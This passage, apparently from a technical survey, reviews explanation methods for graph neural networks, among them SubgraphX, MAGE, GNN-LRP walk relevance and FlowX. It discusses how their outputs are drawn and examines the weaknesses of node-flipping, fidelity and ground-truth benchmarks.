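*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which returns a single connected subgraph instead of a table of interactions. It finds this subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible choices and gradually concentrates on the branches that have scored well. Each descent through the tree starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping only the largest piece if a removal splits the graph. The descent ends when the remaining subgraph is small enough, and after 20 descents the method returns the best small subgraph found.

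SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. It estimates this value from 100 random sets of the other players. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero but keeps their edges, because Yuan and colleagues consider graphs very sensitive to structural changes. Zeros also avoid a failure of the average baseline on the BA-2motif dataset they used, where every node's features are all 1s. Replacing them with the average would change nothing, so every interaction would be zero.

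A subgraph's score measures what its nodes together add to the prediction, whether or not those nodes interact. In the two-layer chain, SubgraphX's scoring rule would give {A, B} a score of 5 if applied to the raw output, but A contributes all of it.

SubgraphX saves time by including only nodes within L edges of the candidate as players, where L is the number of layers. All other nodes stay masked. For predictions about a whole graph, this can miss interactions, because two nodes up to 2L edges apart can both send messages to a node between them. In the one-layer example, A's only neighbour is B, so C would stay masked and A would get 0 instead of its full Shapley value of ½.

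Yuan and colleagues tested the restriction on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 865.4 seconds when all nodes could be players, and its fidelity was about the same (0.55 and 0.53). The restriction therefore did little harm to the choice of subgraph in this test, though it may have changed individual scores. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds but had a fidelity of only 0.19.

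### Interactions that follow the graph's connections

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, delete absent nodes instead of masking them. Deletion often leaves disconnected pieces unlike the graphs the network was trained on. To compute their Myerson–Taylor index, they therefore run the network on each connected piece separately, add the outputs, and apply the Shapley–Taylor formula to these sums.

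With this rule, a disconnected set has no Möbius interaction of its own. The rule changes nothing in the chain, because the output for A and C without B is already 1 + 2 = 3. In other cases, it can replace the network's actual output with a sum. If the readout took an average, for example, the network would return 1.5 for these two nodes, but the index would still use 3. The rule also solves only part of the original problem, since a connected fragment of a molecule can differ from the training data as much as a disconnected one.

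Their explanation method, MAGE, calculates this index for all pairs of nodes, using random sampling to limit the computation. It then looks for several connected groups of nodes that don't overlap and whose pair scores have the largest totals, whether positive or negative. A group with a negative total counts against the prediction. SubgraphX isn't designed to find such groups because it searches for the highest score. MAGE also calculates the pair scores only once, whereas SubgraphX has to score every new candidate. Across ten datasets and three types of graph network, Bui and colleagues report that MAGE improves explanation accuracy by up to 27.55% over the best of seven other methods.

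Working with connected pieces can save computation even when the full graph is connected, because subsets of its nodes can be disconnected. Muschalik and colleagues argue instead that it saves none on their datasets, because all of their graphs are connected. A path of 30 nodes is connected, for example, but only 465 of its roughly one billion subsets are. An exact calculation of the Myerson–Taylor index would need to run the network only on those 465, however many layers the network had. The saving is smaller for denser graphs, which have many more connected subsets.

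## Reading and drawing walk explanations

A complete list of walk scores is often too long to read, and drawing the walks is difficult because so many of them run along the same edges. This is true even for small molecules. For example, 1,4-naphthalenediamine consists of two carbon rings that share a bond, with two NH₂ groups on one ring. Excluding hydrogen, it has only 12 atoms and 13 bonds, but a three-layer network with self-connections has 422 walks on it.

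| Different bonds in the walk | Number of walks |
|---|---|
| 0 (stays at one atom) | 12 |
| 1 | 182 |
| 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 48 |

Only 48 of these walks cross three different bonds. The other 374 stay at an atom for at least one step or go back along a bond. The bond between the two rings is part of 74 walks. Their scores may be positive or negative, but a drawing has only one line to show them all.

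### Colour and opacity

Schnake and colleagues draw walks as lines over the graph, with red for positive relevance and blue for negative. Circles stand for walks that stay at a node. In their drawings of molecules, more opaque lines show stronger scores.

Drawing the walks can work well for a short sentence. Schnake and colleagues trained a GCN to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. It classified about 77% of the test sentences correctly. For a sentence with mixed sentiment, the drawing shows positive walks over "the best movies" and negative walks over "boring pictures".

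They compared this network with a bag-of-words model, which scores each word separately and is equivalent to a graph network with no message-passing layers. The simpler model scored "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't". The graph network combined the two words correctly. Readers can confirm which model was right, but one sentence doesn't show that the network handles negation reliably.

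Another drawing shows the walks for a sarcastic sentence that the network wrongly classified as positive. The strongest walks covered short phrases such as "more entertained", and Schnake and colleagues conclude that these walks were too local to capture the sarcasm. The network has two layers according to the paper's main text and three according to its appendix, so a walk could include at most three or four words. Their explanation is plausible, but a network could also fail to recognise sarcasm even if it combined all the relevant words.

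Opacity becomes misleading when many walks overlap. Twenty overlapping lines with 10% opacity each have a combined opacity of 88%, so many weak walks can look like one strong walk. Where red and blue lines overlap, the visible colour also depends on which line the program draws last.

### Showing only the top walks

A simpler drawing shows only the K most relevant walks. Xiong and colleagues used their approximate search to find the ten most relevant walks for 1,4-naphthalenediamine, which a network had classified as mutagenic. These walks highlighted an NH₂ group joined to an aromatic (benzene-like) carbon ring. Chemists already associate this combination with mutagenicity, which independently supports the explanation.

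The top ten walks leave out the evidence against the prediction. A drawing of all walks also marks carbon atoms on the right side of the molecule as evidence that it isn't mutagenic. The network predicted that naphthalene, which has the same two rings but no NH₂ groups, wasn't mutagenic. The full drawing for naphthalene marks the bond between the rings as evidence for mutagenicity, but the top ten walks omit this evidence. As a possible explanation for the score, Xiong and colleagues suggest that fused rings could indicate mutagenicity in some other molecules.

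Leaving out negative evidence can make a close decision look clear. Ten walks with a total relevance of 5 could explain an output of 5, or an output of 0.5 if other walks contribute −4.5. On a graph small enough to list every walk, a caption could give the positive and negative totals alongside the top walks.

The top walks may also repeat the same finding. In the synthetic graph whose top 54 neuron-level walks tied, at least 42 of the first 50 moved among the same five nodes. A single score for those five nodes together would be more useful to a reader.

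The choice of K affects what a reader concludes. For one positive film review, the top ten walks highlighted "the value and respect" but left out "epic cinema", which Xiong and colleagues agree also supports the prediction. For a negative review, the top ten highlighted "because" and "acts goofy", while the full drawing emphasised "goofy" and "time". Xiong and colleagues found the full drawing less intuitive. But the network may have relied on "time", and choosing K to produce a more sensible picture could hide that.

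A short list of walks is most useful when the answer is a small number of routes. In the simulated epidemic, Xiong and colleagues explain a prediction about one person. The infection could have reached this person by only three routes. These were the three most relevant walks, and the top one was the route the infection actually took. Integrated gradients for nodes and edges did not rank the parts of these routes highest. The simulation recorded every infection, so this reading can be checked directly, unlike most readings of molecules and sentences.

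### Separating walks by length

Long and short walks can show different things about a prediction, as in SchNet's predictions of energy and dipole moment. Schnake and colleagues defined energy so that a higher value means a molecule is harder to break apart.

For paracetamol, most of the relevance for energy came from walks that stayed at one atom or used a single edge. Bonds in the aromatic ring and other bonds of higher order made large positive contributions, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Bond order is the number of electron pairs two atoms share.

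Schnake and colleagues then averaged the contributions of each type of bond over 1,000 molecules, and the averages rose with bond order. This agrees with established chemistry, because higher-order bonds generally take more energy to break. SchNet doesn't receive bond types, so it must have inferred the difference from other information. It could have used the distances between atoms, which it does receive, because higher-order bonds tend to be shorter. The agreement supports the ranking of bond types but doesn't show that the scores, which are in arbitrary units, match real bond energies.

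SchNet also connects atoms up to 2.5 ångströms apart, whether or not they are bonded, so one-edge walks usually but not always follow bonds.

The dipole moment explanation for paracetamol forms a gradient from one end of the molecule to the other, matching the positive and negative poles. Schnake and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 molecules. They scaled each molecule to the same length along its dipole, measured the absolute relevance at each position, and corrected for the number of atoms there. The contributions again lined up with the poles.

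This result also has outside support, but we learn less from it about the network's strategy. A dipole moment depends on the charges and the distance between them, so any accurate network should respond strongly to charged atoms near the ends of the molecule.

One drawing couldn't show all the detail, so Schnake and colleagues used a separate panel for each number of edges. They interpret the panels for paracetamol as follows:

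| Edges in the walk | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Properties of single atoms, especially how strongly they attract electrons |
| 1 | The molecule's two poles, with hints of smaller local dipoles |
| 2 | A complex pattern that is harder to locate in the molecule |
| 3 | Broader effects that seem to reduce the contributions of one-edge walks |

The first two interpretations match known chemical properties. The suggestion that three-edge walks reduce the effect of shorter ones is only plausible, since it comes from comparing panels for one molecule. The panels also don't show that predicting a dipole requires long walks, because one-edge walks already identify the poles.

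Separate panels can reveal contributions that partly cancel. If one-edge walks contribute 5 in some region and three-edge walks contribute −3, a combined score would be only 2. However, sizes are harder to compare if the panels use different scales. Schnake and colleagues raised the relevance of two- and three-edge walks to the power of 0.7 to make them easier to see. A score that is one hundredth the size of another then looks about one twenty-fifth as large. The adjusted scores also no longer add up to the original total, since two walks with a relevance of 0.5 become 0.62 each and sum to 1.24 instead of 1.

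### Adding walks up

Many readers don't need a score for every walk and would prefer one score for each bond or chemical group. Schnake and colleagues point out that walk scores can be combined into scores for nodes, edges, or structures such as trees and cycles. The resulting scores depend on the rule used to combine them.

In the three-node chain A–B–C, the walks that use A–B have a total relevance of 6, and those that use B–C have a total of 9. These totals overlap because A→B→C counts towards both. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues instead gave each edge the score of the most relevant walk that contains it. In the chain, both edges would get 2, so this score wouldn't show that B–C carries more relevance overall.

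Sums can also hide disagreement, because positive and negative walks through the same edge cancel.

In their 2022 paper on subgraph attribution, Xiong and colleagues combined walks by the chemical elements they visit. Their example is a molecule that a network correctly classified as mutagenic. For carbon (C), nitrogen (N) and oxygen (O), they calculated the joint contribution

I(CNO) = R(CNO) − R(CN) − R(CO) − R(NO) + R(C) + R(N) + R(O).

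R(CN) is the total relevance of all walks that stay on carbon and nitrogen atoms. I(CNO) applies the Möbius formula to elements instead of nodes, so it includes only the walks that visit all three elements. A walk from oxygen through nitrogen to two ring carbons counts towards I(CNO), while one that moves only between nitrogen and oxygen counts towards I(NO).

The element pairs carbon-nitrogen and nitrogen-oxygen both had strong joint contributions. In the molecule, these elements formed an NO₂ group attached to an aromatic ring. The element scores alone don't identify the group, because they add up walks from every part of the molecule. Readers also need the drawing to see where the relevant atoms are.

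Xiong and colleagues cite Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005) as experimental support for the link between this group and mutagenicity. The dataset comes from the same study, so the study is good evidence that the network learned a pattern chemists had found in these molecules, but it isn't a fully independent check.

Other interpretations are harder to confirm. Xiong and colleagues interpret relevant carbon–nitrogen bonds in one non-mutagenic molecule as a sign of chemical stability. In 1,4-naphthalenediamine, however, they identify a group containing carbon–nitrogen bonds as mutagenic. Both readings could be right because the surrounding atoms differ, but a chemical explanation found after seeing the drawing is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

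### Summaries in logical terms

The same calculation can produce a symbolic summary, with a score for each logical statement instead of each walk. In the film review, a reader might compare the relevance from walks that visit both "didn't" and "like" with the relevance from walks that visit "like" but not "didn't".

In the chain, the relevance of walks that visit both A and C is

R(ABC) − R(AB) − R(BC) + R(B) = 15 − 4 − 8 + 0 = 3.

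The remaining relevance divides just as clearly:

| Condition | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Visits A and C | 3 |
| Visits A but not C | 4 |
| Visits C but not A | 8 |
| Visits neither | 0 |

These four scores add up to 15 and can be calculated using subgraph relevance, without listing the walks. Like Möbius interactions, they don't show the direction of travel. The number of possible combinations doubles with each node added to the question, so someone has to choose a few statements to test and may overlook an effect that none of them describes.

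### Arrows in images

Schnake and colleagues treated the image network VGG-16 as a graph network whose nodes are positions in the image. VGG-16 has too many layers to draw each complete walk, so they divided it into blocks of layers. For each block, they recorded where relevance entered and left, and summed over all the routes in between. They then drew one arrow from each input position to the relevance-weighted average of the output positions.

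For an image of a teapot, block 3 appeared to detect edges. In block 4, the arrows converged on parts such as the handle and spout, and in block 5 on the centre of the teapot. Schnake and colleagues interpret this as the network assembling edges into parts and parts into a whole. An ordinary heat map would show which positions matter but not where their information goes next.

In another image, an arm is holding a dumbbell. The arrows for the arm and the dumbbell were separate in blocks 3 and 4, then converged near the wrist in block 5. Researchers already knew that image networks could use an arm as evidence for a dumbbell, which supports the finding that this network relies on the arm. The new claim is that block 5 combines the two objects into a single concept.

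The arrows support this claim less strongly than they seem to, because each one shows an average. Suppose half of a position's relevance goes to the middle of the dumbbell and half to the middle of the arm. The arrow would point between them, where none of the relevance went. Arrows that converge near the wrist could mean that the objects' information meets there or that it divides between two other places. The scores for individual output positions could distinguish these cases.

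Negative relevance can make the average even harder to interpret. If positions 0 and 10 on a line have relevance 3 and −1, the weighted average is −5, which is not between the two positions.

### Averaging over many predictions

Drawings of single predictions can reveal a bias only if someone looks at the right example. Schnake and colleagues found that, in one film review, the network treated "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence. They then averaged the walk scores for each combination of words over the whole dataset and listed the most positive and most negative combinations.

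Most of the top single words made sense. "Solidly" and "wonderfully" were among the most positive, and "vulgar" and "gimmicky" were among the most negative. But the positive words also included the name "lewis", which has no sentiment of its own. Averaging made this bias visible without anyone having to inspect many drawings.

A network may learn a name bias accurately from its data, since reviews that mention a particular actor may really be more positive. But the name is a poor basis for classifying a new review. Replacing the name with another and running the network again would test how much the name itself affects the prediction.

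The longer combinations are harder to interpret. Schnake and colleagues describe "charlie sorry" as clearly negative, but "charlie" is also a name, and the pair's average doesn't show how much of the effect comes from "sorry" alone. One of the most positive combinations, "dyspeptic touching wonderfully", is unlikely to occur in many reviews, so its average may come from a single review. Listing the number of occurrences next to each average would help readers judge this.

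Averages can also hide effects that depend on context. If a walk has relevance 2 in half of the sentences that contain it and −2 in the other half, its average relevance is 0. Grouping the sentences by predicted sentiment, or by whether they contain a negation, might reveal the difference in relevance.

### Hypergraphs for sets of nodes

Muschalik and colleagues draw joint effects as sets of nodes instead of routes. Their SI-Graph shows Shapley interactions on a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two nodes, so one shape can represent the joint effect of three or more atoms. The complete set of scores adds up to the network's output, which isn't generally true of a list of top walks.

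The drawing quickly becomes crowded as the user allows larger sets. Many of these sets may have a score of zero, but the shapes drawn for the rest can still overlap. Hiding the sets with small scores makes the drawing clearer, but the scores shown then no longer add up to the model's output.

Walk scores can also be drawn on a hypergraph by adding up the scores of all walks that visit exactly the same nodes. For 1,4-naphthalenediamine, this reduces the 422 walks to 67 sets without changing their total relevance. Twelve of these sets are single atoms and 13 are pairs joined by a bond, so an ordinary heat map could show them by colouring the atoms and bonds. The other 42 need additional shapes. The drawing would not show the order in which each walk visits its atoms, but it would still distinguish an atom's own contribution from its joint contribution with others.

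## Testing higher-order explanations

A trained network contains no record of how relevant each walk was, so researchers can only test walk scores indirectly. They can add or remove parts of the graph and check whether the change in output matches the explanation. They can also build a dataset whose labels depend on a known pattern or route and check whether the explanation highlights it.

### Node-flipping

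Pixel-flipping tests an explanation of an image by removing pixels in order of relevance and recording how the output changes. Schnake and colleagues adapted it to graphs as node-flipping, which works in three steps:

1. Use the explanation to estimate the contribution of any set of nodes. For node scores, this is the sum of the scores in the set. For edge scores, it is the sum over the edges inside the set, and for walk scores, the sum over the walks that stay inside it.
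2. Use these estimates to put the nodes in order. The activation task starts with an empty graph and keeps adding the node that gives the highest estimate. The pruning task starts with the full graph and keeps removing the node that changes the estimate least.
3. Run the network after every step and average the results. For activation, the result is the output, so higher is better. For pruning, it is the distance from the original output, so lower is better.

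The activation task for the three-node chain A–B–C, with features 1, 0 and 2, gives these results:

| Explanation | Estimate for {A, C} | Estimate for {B, C} | Order of adding nodes | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node scores | 15 | 10 | C, A, B | 2, 3, 15 | 6.67 |
| Edge scores (integrated gradients) | 4.5 | 10 | C, B, A | 2, 8, 15 | 8.33 |
| Walk scores | 3 | 8 | C, B, A | 2, 8, 15 | 8.33 |

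The node scores rank B last because its feature is 0, although most messages pass through it. The walk scores predict the outputs exactly. The edge scores don't, but they rank the nodes in the same order as the walk scores and so do equally well on node-flipping. This test evaluates only the order, so it can miss differences between explanations.

The greedy search can also put walk scores at a disadvantage. In the first traffic model, where signals travel from v1 through v2 to v3 and from v5 through v2 to v4, the output is 0 until all three nodes of one route are present. A correct walk explanation therefore gives every set of one or two nodes an estimate of 0. The search looks only one node ahead, so it cannot favor v1 and v2 over v1 and v5. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the performance of higher-order methods. They suggest reducing the problem by occasionally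 choosing a node by its own score instead.

The test also adds up GNNExplainer's scores, which doesn't suit them because GNNExplainer learns a mask instead of dividing the network's output into shares. The test uses the mask's raw values, before the sigmoid function turns them into values between 0 and 1. Schnake and colleagues describe the estimate for the full graph as equal to the network's output for every method, but this is true of methods that conserve the output, not of GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer's results are still good.

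### Activation and pruning results

Schnake and colleagues ran both tasks on seven networks. Three were trained on the synthetic 20-node graphs, one classified the sentiment of sentences, two were versions of SchNet for molecules, and one was the image network VGG-16, treated as a graph of 14 × 14 positions. These are the activation scores for all except SchNet, whose scores appeared in the earlier comparison of walk and node explanations:

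| Network | Random | Node scores, gradient × input | Node scores, LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 1.86 | 2.72 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 1.39 | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.23 | 3.92 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 0.04 | −0.87 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 2.29 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 15.27 | 19.34 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 19.95 | 20.05 |
| VGG-16 | 7.90 | 9.46 | 13.18 | – | 12.03 | 14.04 |

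GNN-LRP had the highest score on every network except the sentiment network, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 and GNN-LRP 20.05. Its lead was often small. On the synthetic GIN, GNNExplainer achieved 96% of GNN-LRP's improvement over a random order, and node-level LRP achieved 87%. On SchNet's energy predictions, walk, edge and node scores were almost tied.

GNN-LRP did better on the pruning task, where lower scores are better:

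| Network | Random | Node scores, gradient × input | Node scores, LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 3.39 | 2.36 | 2.55 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 4.89 | 3.96 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 2.85 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 3.77 | 4.35 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.22 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 22.89 | 21.43 | 21.16 | 20.37 | 20.72 | 20.12 |
| SchNet, energy | 7.97 | 5.44 | same as gradient × input | 5.43 | same as GNN-LRP | 5.39 |
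| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.61 | 0.40 | same as gradient × input | 0.28 | same as GNN-LRP | 0.26 |
| VGG-16 | 11.47 | 10.02 | 6.67 | – | 7.78 | 6.05 |

GNN-LRP had the best score on all seven networks here, so it led in 13 of the 14 comparisons overall. Schnake and colleagues conclude that it is "systematically the best method in our benchmark". That overlooks the sentiment result, where it did not lead. The tables also give no error ranges, so we can't tell whether the smallest differences would persist on other graphs.

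GNN-LRP's lead comes partly from its rule for dividing relevance, not only from scoring walks. GNN-GI also scores walks, but it uses gradient times input instead of LRP. On VGG-16, switching from GNN-GI to GNN-LRP raised the activation score from 12.03 to 14.04, while switching from node-level LRP to GNN-LRP raised it only from 13.18 to 14.04. Node-level LRP also beat GNN-GI on activation for all three synthetic networks, so a noisy walk score can be less useful than a more stable node score.

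On SchNet the two rules are identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of using walks. On the pruning task, node scores achieved 98% of the walk scores' improvement over a random order for energy, but only 60% for the dipole moment. GNNExplainer achieved 94% for the dipole moment, which suggests that most of the benefit on this test came from scoring connections between atoms rather than from following complete walks.

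In their 2022 paper on subgraph attribution, Xiong and colleagues used similar tests for their generalised subgraph relevance, which counts walks that leave a set of nodes but discounts them by α. The tests covered two classes and two tasks on each of two datasets, MUTAG (molecules) and Graph-SST2 (sentences). With the best α for each method, subgraph relevance did better than GNNExplainer, a gradient heat map and class activation mapping in six of the eight cases.

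To give GNNExplainer a comparable setting, Xiong and colleagues also counted edges that cross the boundary of a set, discounted by α. This makes the comparison fairer, but they still chose α after seeing how each value performed. Someone explaining a new prediction would have to choose α in advance, and the best value may differ between groups of graphs, so the six wins may overstate how well the method works in practice.

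Activation and pruning both run the network on graphs that keep the nodes an explanation ranks highest. If the pruning order is the reverse of the activation order, the two tasks use the same subgraphs. Neither task checks whether removing the most important nodes changes the prediction. If either of two routes is enough for a prediction, an explanation that finds only one of them can do well on both tasks. The fidelity tests for FlowX include this removal check.

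### Converting walks into edges

Gui and colleagues, who developed FlowX, measured fidelity in two ways. Let p(G) be the probability the network gives to its original prediction for graph G, and let S be the edges an explanation selects. The scores, averaged over many graphs, are

Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S),

Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone).

A high Fidelity+ means that the prediction depends on the selected edges, and a low Fidelity− means that those edges are enough to preserve it. Both scores vary with the number of edges selected, so Gui and colleagues compared methods at the same sparsity, the share of edges left unselected.

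This test requires every explanation to rank edges. Gui and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all walks that use it. For node explanations, an edge gets the average score of the two nodes it joins. SubgraphX returns a single subgraph, so all edges inside it count as selected.

Converting node scores to edge scores can put them at a disadvantage. In the chain, the node scores are 5, 0 and 10, so the edge B–C gets (0 + 10)/2 = 5. If the same rule applies to self-connections, C's self-connection gets 10 and ranks higher. But removing B–C lowers the output by 9, while removing C's self-connection lowers it by 4. The node scores correctly divided the output among the features, but became misleading once they were converted into a ranking of edges.

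Gui and colleagues marked five groups of atoms that they considered relevant in a molecule from ClinTox, a drug toxicity dataset. DeepLIFT, a node-based method, found all five, while GNNExplainer found only four but had much higher fidelity. Gui and colleagues attribute this to DeepLIFT's focus on the atoms' self-connections and conclude that connections between atoms matter more. However, converting DeepLIFT's node scores into edge scores may have caused that focus. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the original scores. Gui and colleagues acknowledge more generally that this conversion loses substantial information.

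Converting walk scores to edge scores removes the route information that the test was supposed to evaluate. The two traffic models send their signals along different routes, but in both, a correct walk explanation gives each of the four roads a score of 1 after conversion. If someone explains model 1 with the routes of model 2, every walk score is wrong, but the edge scores are the same as for the correct explanation. Any fidelity test based on those edge scores therefore gives both explanations the same result.

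Node-flipping retains more information because it estimates the contribution of each set of nodes directly from the walks. In model 1, v1, v2 and v3 produce an output of 1 without the other nodes, while v1, v2 and v4 produce nothing. The correct explanation predicts this difference and the wrong one reverses it. But node-flipping can't test the direction of a walk. In the chain, A→B→C has a score of 1 and C→B→A has a score of 2. Swapping those scores leaves the estimate for every set of nodes unchanged, because both walks visit the same three nodes.

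Higher-order explanations are hard to test because an experimenter can remove layer edges but not single walks. In a linear network, comparing joint removals with single removals isolates a walk's contribution, as with A→B→C in the chain. In a network with T layers, this calculation needs one run for each of the 2^T combinations of the walk's layer edges. A three-layer network needs eight runs per walk, so checking the top ten walks would take at most 80 runs. The activation, pruning and fidelity tests don't use this calculation.

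The calculation is less conclusive in a nonlinear network, because removing a layer edge can switch a ReLU on or off and so change what other walks contribute. A mismatch could then come from an interaction that the walk score isn't meant to include. The calculation would still test the claim that the steps of a walk matter together, which edge rankings can't test.

### Graphs unlike the training data

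Removal tests assume that the network's output on the reduced graph is meaningful. Node-flipping starts with an empty graph, so its early steps apply a network trained on complete molecules to only one or two atoms. The output may depend more on how unusual the graph is than on the atoms themselves. In a GCN, deletion also changes the weights of the remaining edges, as it did in the rescaled chain.

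A set of connected atoms may look more like a training molecule than the same number of scattered atoms. An explanation that selects connected atoms could therefore score higher even if the network relied on atoms spread across the molecule.

Some proposed versions of fidelity aim to be more robust by keeping the test graphs closer to the training data. They delete a small random sample of the selected edges, rather than all of them at once, and average the results over many samples. If an explanation selects ten of a molecule's 62 edges and the test deletes each of the ten with a probability of 0.1, it deletes one edge on average. The molecule stays largely intact, but the changes in the output are smaller and the test needs more runs.

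For higher-order explanations, gentle removal has a further disadvantage. If an experimenter always deletes the roads from v1 to v2 and from v2 to v3, model 1 outputs 1 and model 2 outputs 0. If each road disappears with a probability of 0.1, the average outputs are

- model 1: 0.9 · 0.9 + 1 = 1.81,
- model 2: 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.80.

The difference between the models shrinks from 1 to 0.01 because both roads disappear together in only 1% of the samples. The sampled graphs look more like the training data, but the test can barely detect the joint effect that distinguishes the routes. Deleting only a few complete pairs or walks at a time would keep more of that effect.

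### Recovering routes of infection

When the correct explanation is known for a dataset, researchers can compare a method's explanation with it instead of testing the explanation by deleting parts of the graph. Xiong and colleagues could do this with the simulated epidemic in their 2023 paper on walk search, because the simulation records the route of every infection.

Each scenario starts with 20 infected people out of 1,000. In each of four time steps, every infected person infects each neighbour with probability 0.6, and nobody recovers. A four-layer GCN receives the graph and the initial infections and predicts who will be infected after four steps. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 80 scenarios and tested it on 20 others.

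The simulation involves chance, so no model could predict every infection. To find out how well a model could do, Xiong and colleagues built an oracle that uses the simulation's settings. For each scenario, it repeats the simulation 1,000 times and counts how often each person becomes infected and how often each route occurs. The oracle predicted infections with 83.1% accuracy, and the GCN reached 82.51%.

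The oracle also ranks the possible routes, which matters because even a perfect explanation can't always identify the one that occurred. If two routes to a person are equally likely, the network has no information about which one the simulation used, so a method that lists only one will be wrong half the time.

AMP-ave, the approximate search algorithm for GNN-LRP, placed the actual route among its five most relevant walks for 94.22% of the infections tested, close to the oracle's performance. No existing method could score walks in polynomial time, so Xiong and colleagues built two baselines from integrated gradients for edges, which they chose because it had done best on a similar task in earlier work. Both baselines join the 25 highest-scoring edges into walks. One scores each walk by the sum of its edge scores, and the other uses the product. Both did clearly worse than AMP-ave.

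The two methods that assemble routes from edge scores are at a serious disadvantage because they can't recover a route if even one of its edges is outside the top 25, and because their formulas favour certain lengths. Adding favours longer walks when the scores are positive, and multiplying favours shorter ones when the scores are below 1. For example, a route of two edges with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 has a sum of 0.9 and a product of 0.2, while the first edge alone scores 0.5. The result is good evidence that walk scores work better than these two methods, but it doesn't show that edge scores contain too little information for any method to find the routes.

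A simpler baseline would also be a useful comparison for AMP-ave. It would pick five walks that begin at an initially infected person, either at random or by taking the shortest, without looking inside the neural network. About 620 walks end at each person, and about 2% of people are infected at the start, so on average only about a dozen of those walks begin at an infected person. The average is probably higher for walks ending at infected people, since people with more routes leading to them are more likely to be infected. The comparison would show how much of the 94.22% comes from the explanation and how much from the small number of plausible routes.

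### When the network doesn't use the planted answer

Tests of this kind assume that the network relies on the evidence the researchers planted. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer challenged this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). If a network reaches the right prediction in some other way, an accurate explanation will score poorly, while an inaccurate one that highlights the planted evidence will score well.

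BA-2motif, one of the most common synthetic datasets, shows how this could happen. Each of its 1,000 graphs has 25 nodes, five of which form either a house or a ring, and the network must predict which. Xiong and colleagues trained a three-layer GIN that classified every test graph correctly.

However, a network might be able to classify the graphs without detecting either shape. The five-node house has six edges and the ring has five. If the rest of the graph is a tree and a single edge attaches the shape to it, graphs with a house have 26 edges and graphs with a ring have 25. The dataset's average of 25.48 edges is consistent with this. Every node starts with a feature of 1, so a single layer that adds the features of each node's neighbours to its own, followed by a sum over all nodes, gives 25 + 2 · 26 = 77 for a house and 25 + 2 · 25 = 75 for a ring. A network could classify the graphs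 by this total alone. An accurate explanation would then spread relevance over the whole graph, and would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

This possibility affects how to interpret the published results. In the 2022 paper, Xiong and colleagues checked whether the first five nodes in a subgraph ordering matched the planted shape. The ordering worked best with α close to 0, which excludes walks that leave the set. They explain that the nodes outside the shape are random and so carry no useful information. This is true of how they generated the graphs, except that edge counts might be useful, but it is still an assumption that the trained network doesn't use those nodes.

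In the 2023 paper, Xiong and colleagues ranked edges by the most relevant walk that used them. This ranking recovered all the edges of the planted shape sooner than integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, a gradient heat map and a version of GNN-LRP that scores only edges in the input layer. An explanation would be unlikely to find the shape so well if the network had ignored it, so the result supports both the explanation and the test's assumption that the network uses the shape. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because either the explanation or the assumption could be wrong. The test again evaluates edges, so it doesn't show whether the walks had the right order or direction.

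The objection leads to several rules for designing a better test:

- The planted evidence should be the only evidence for the label. Otherwise, the network can ignore part of it. Gui and colleagues' BA-Infection dataset, which has nothing to do with epidemics despite its name, labels a graph by which of two kinds of shape occurs more often. One kind has up to three more copies than the other, so the network may not need every copy.
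- No simpler property should predict the label. In BA-2motif, adding an unrelated edge to half the graphs in each class would make the edge count much less informative.
- An explanation that ignores the network should score poorly. Examples are choosing the nodes nearest to the target or those with the most connections.
- The network should be about as accurate as possible and have enough layers to use the planted evidence. A network that performs poorly has probably learned something else.

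The simulated epidemic follows the last rule well. The GCN's accuracy is within 0.6 percentage points of the oracle's, and it has four layers for four time steps. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the network traces routes of infection. It could estimate a person's risk from the number of infected people nearby, which would often give a similar prediction. Some people also have several possible routes of infection, so the recorded route isn't always the only evidence. The comparison with the oracle's ranking partly solves this, because the oracle accounts for every possible route.

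An experimenter could test the assumption directly by changing the graph while keeping the simpler property the same. For example, they could move an infected person's connections so that the same number of infected people remain nearby but no route leads to the target. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the network probably relies on the number of infected people, and a correct explanation shouldn't highlight one particular route.

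### Grading message flows directly

Gui and colleagues designed BA-Traffic to test whether explanations can identify routes through a congested intersection. It contains 2,000 graphs, each with 20 intersections and 19 roads. Cars and bikes pass through the intersection with the most roads, and node features indicate the type of traffic. Each graph has either two car routes and one bike route or one car route and two bike routes, and the label indicates which type has more. A GCN and a GIN both classified all the test graphs correctly.

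Gui and colleagues measured how far down its ranking an explanation had to go to include every true route. If k of n items are enough, the score is

full-recall sparsity = 1 − k/n.

An explanation scores high if it covers all the true routes with a small share of the items it ranks. Flow methods rank message flows, while other methods rank edges and have to include every edge of the true routes. Gui and colleagues' chart shows higher scores for flow methods than for edge methods, and they interpret this as evidence that flows are more specific and informative.

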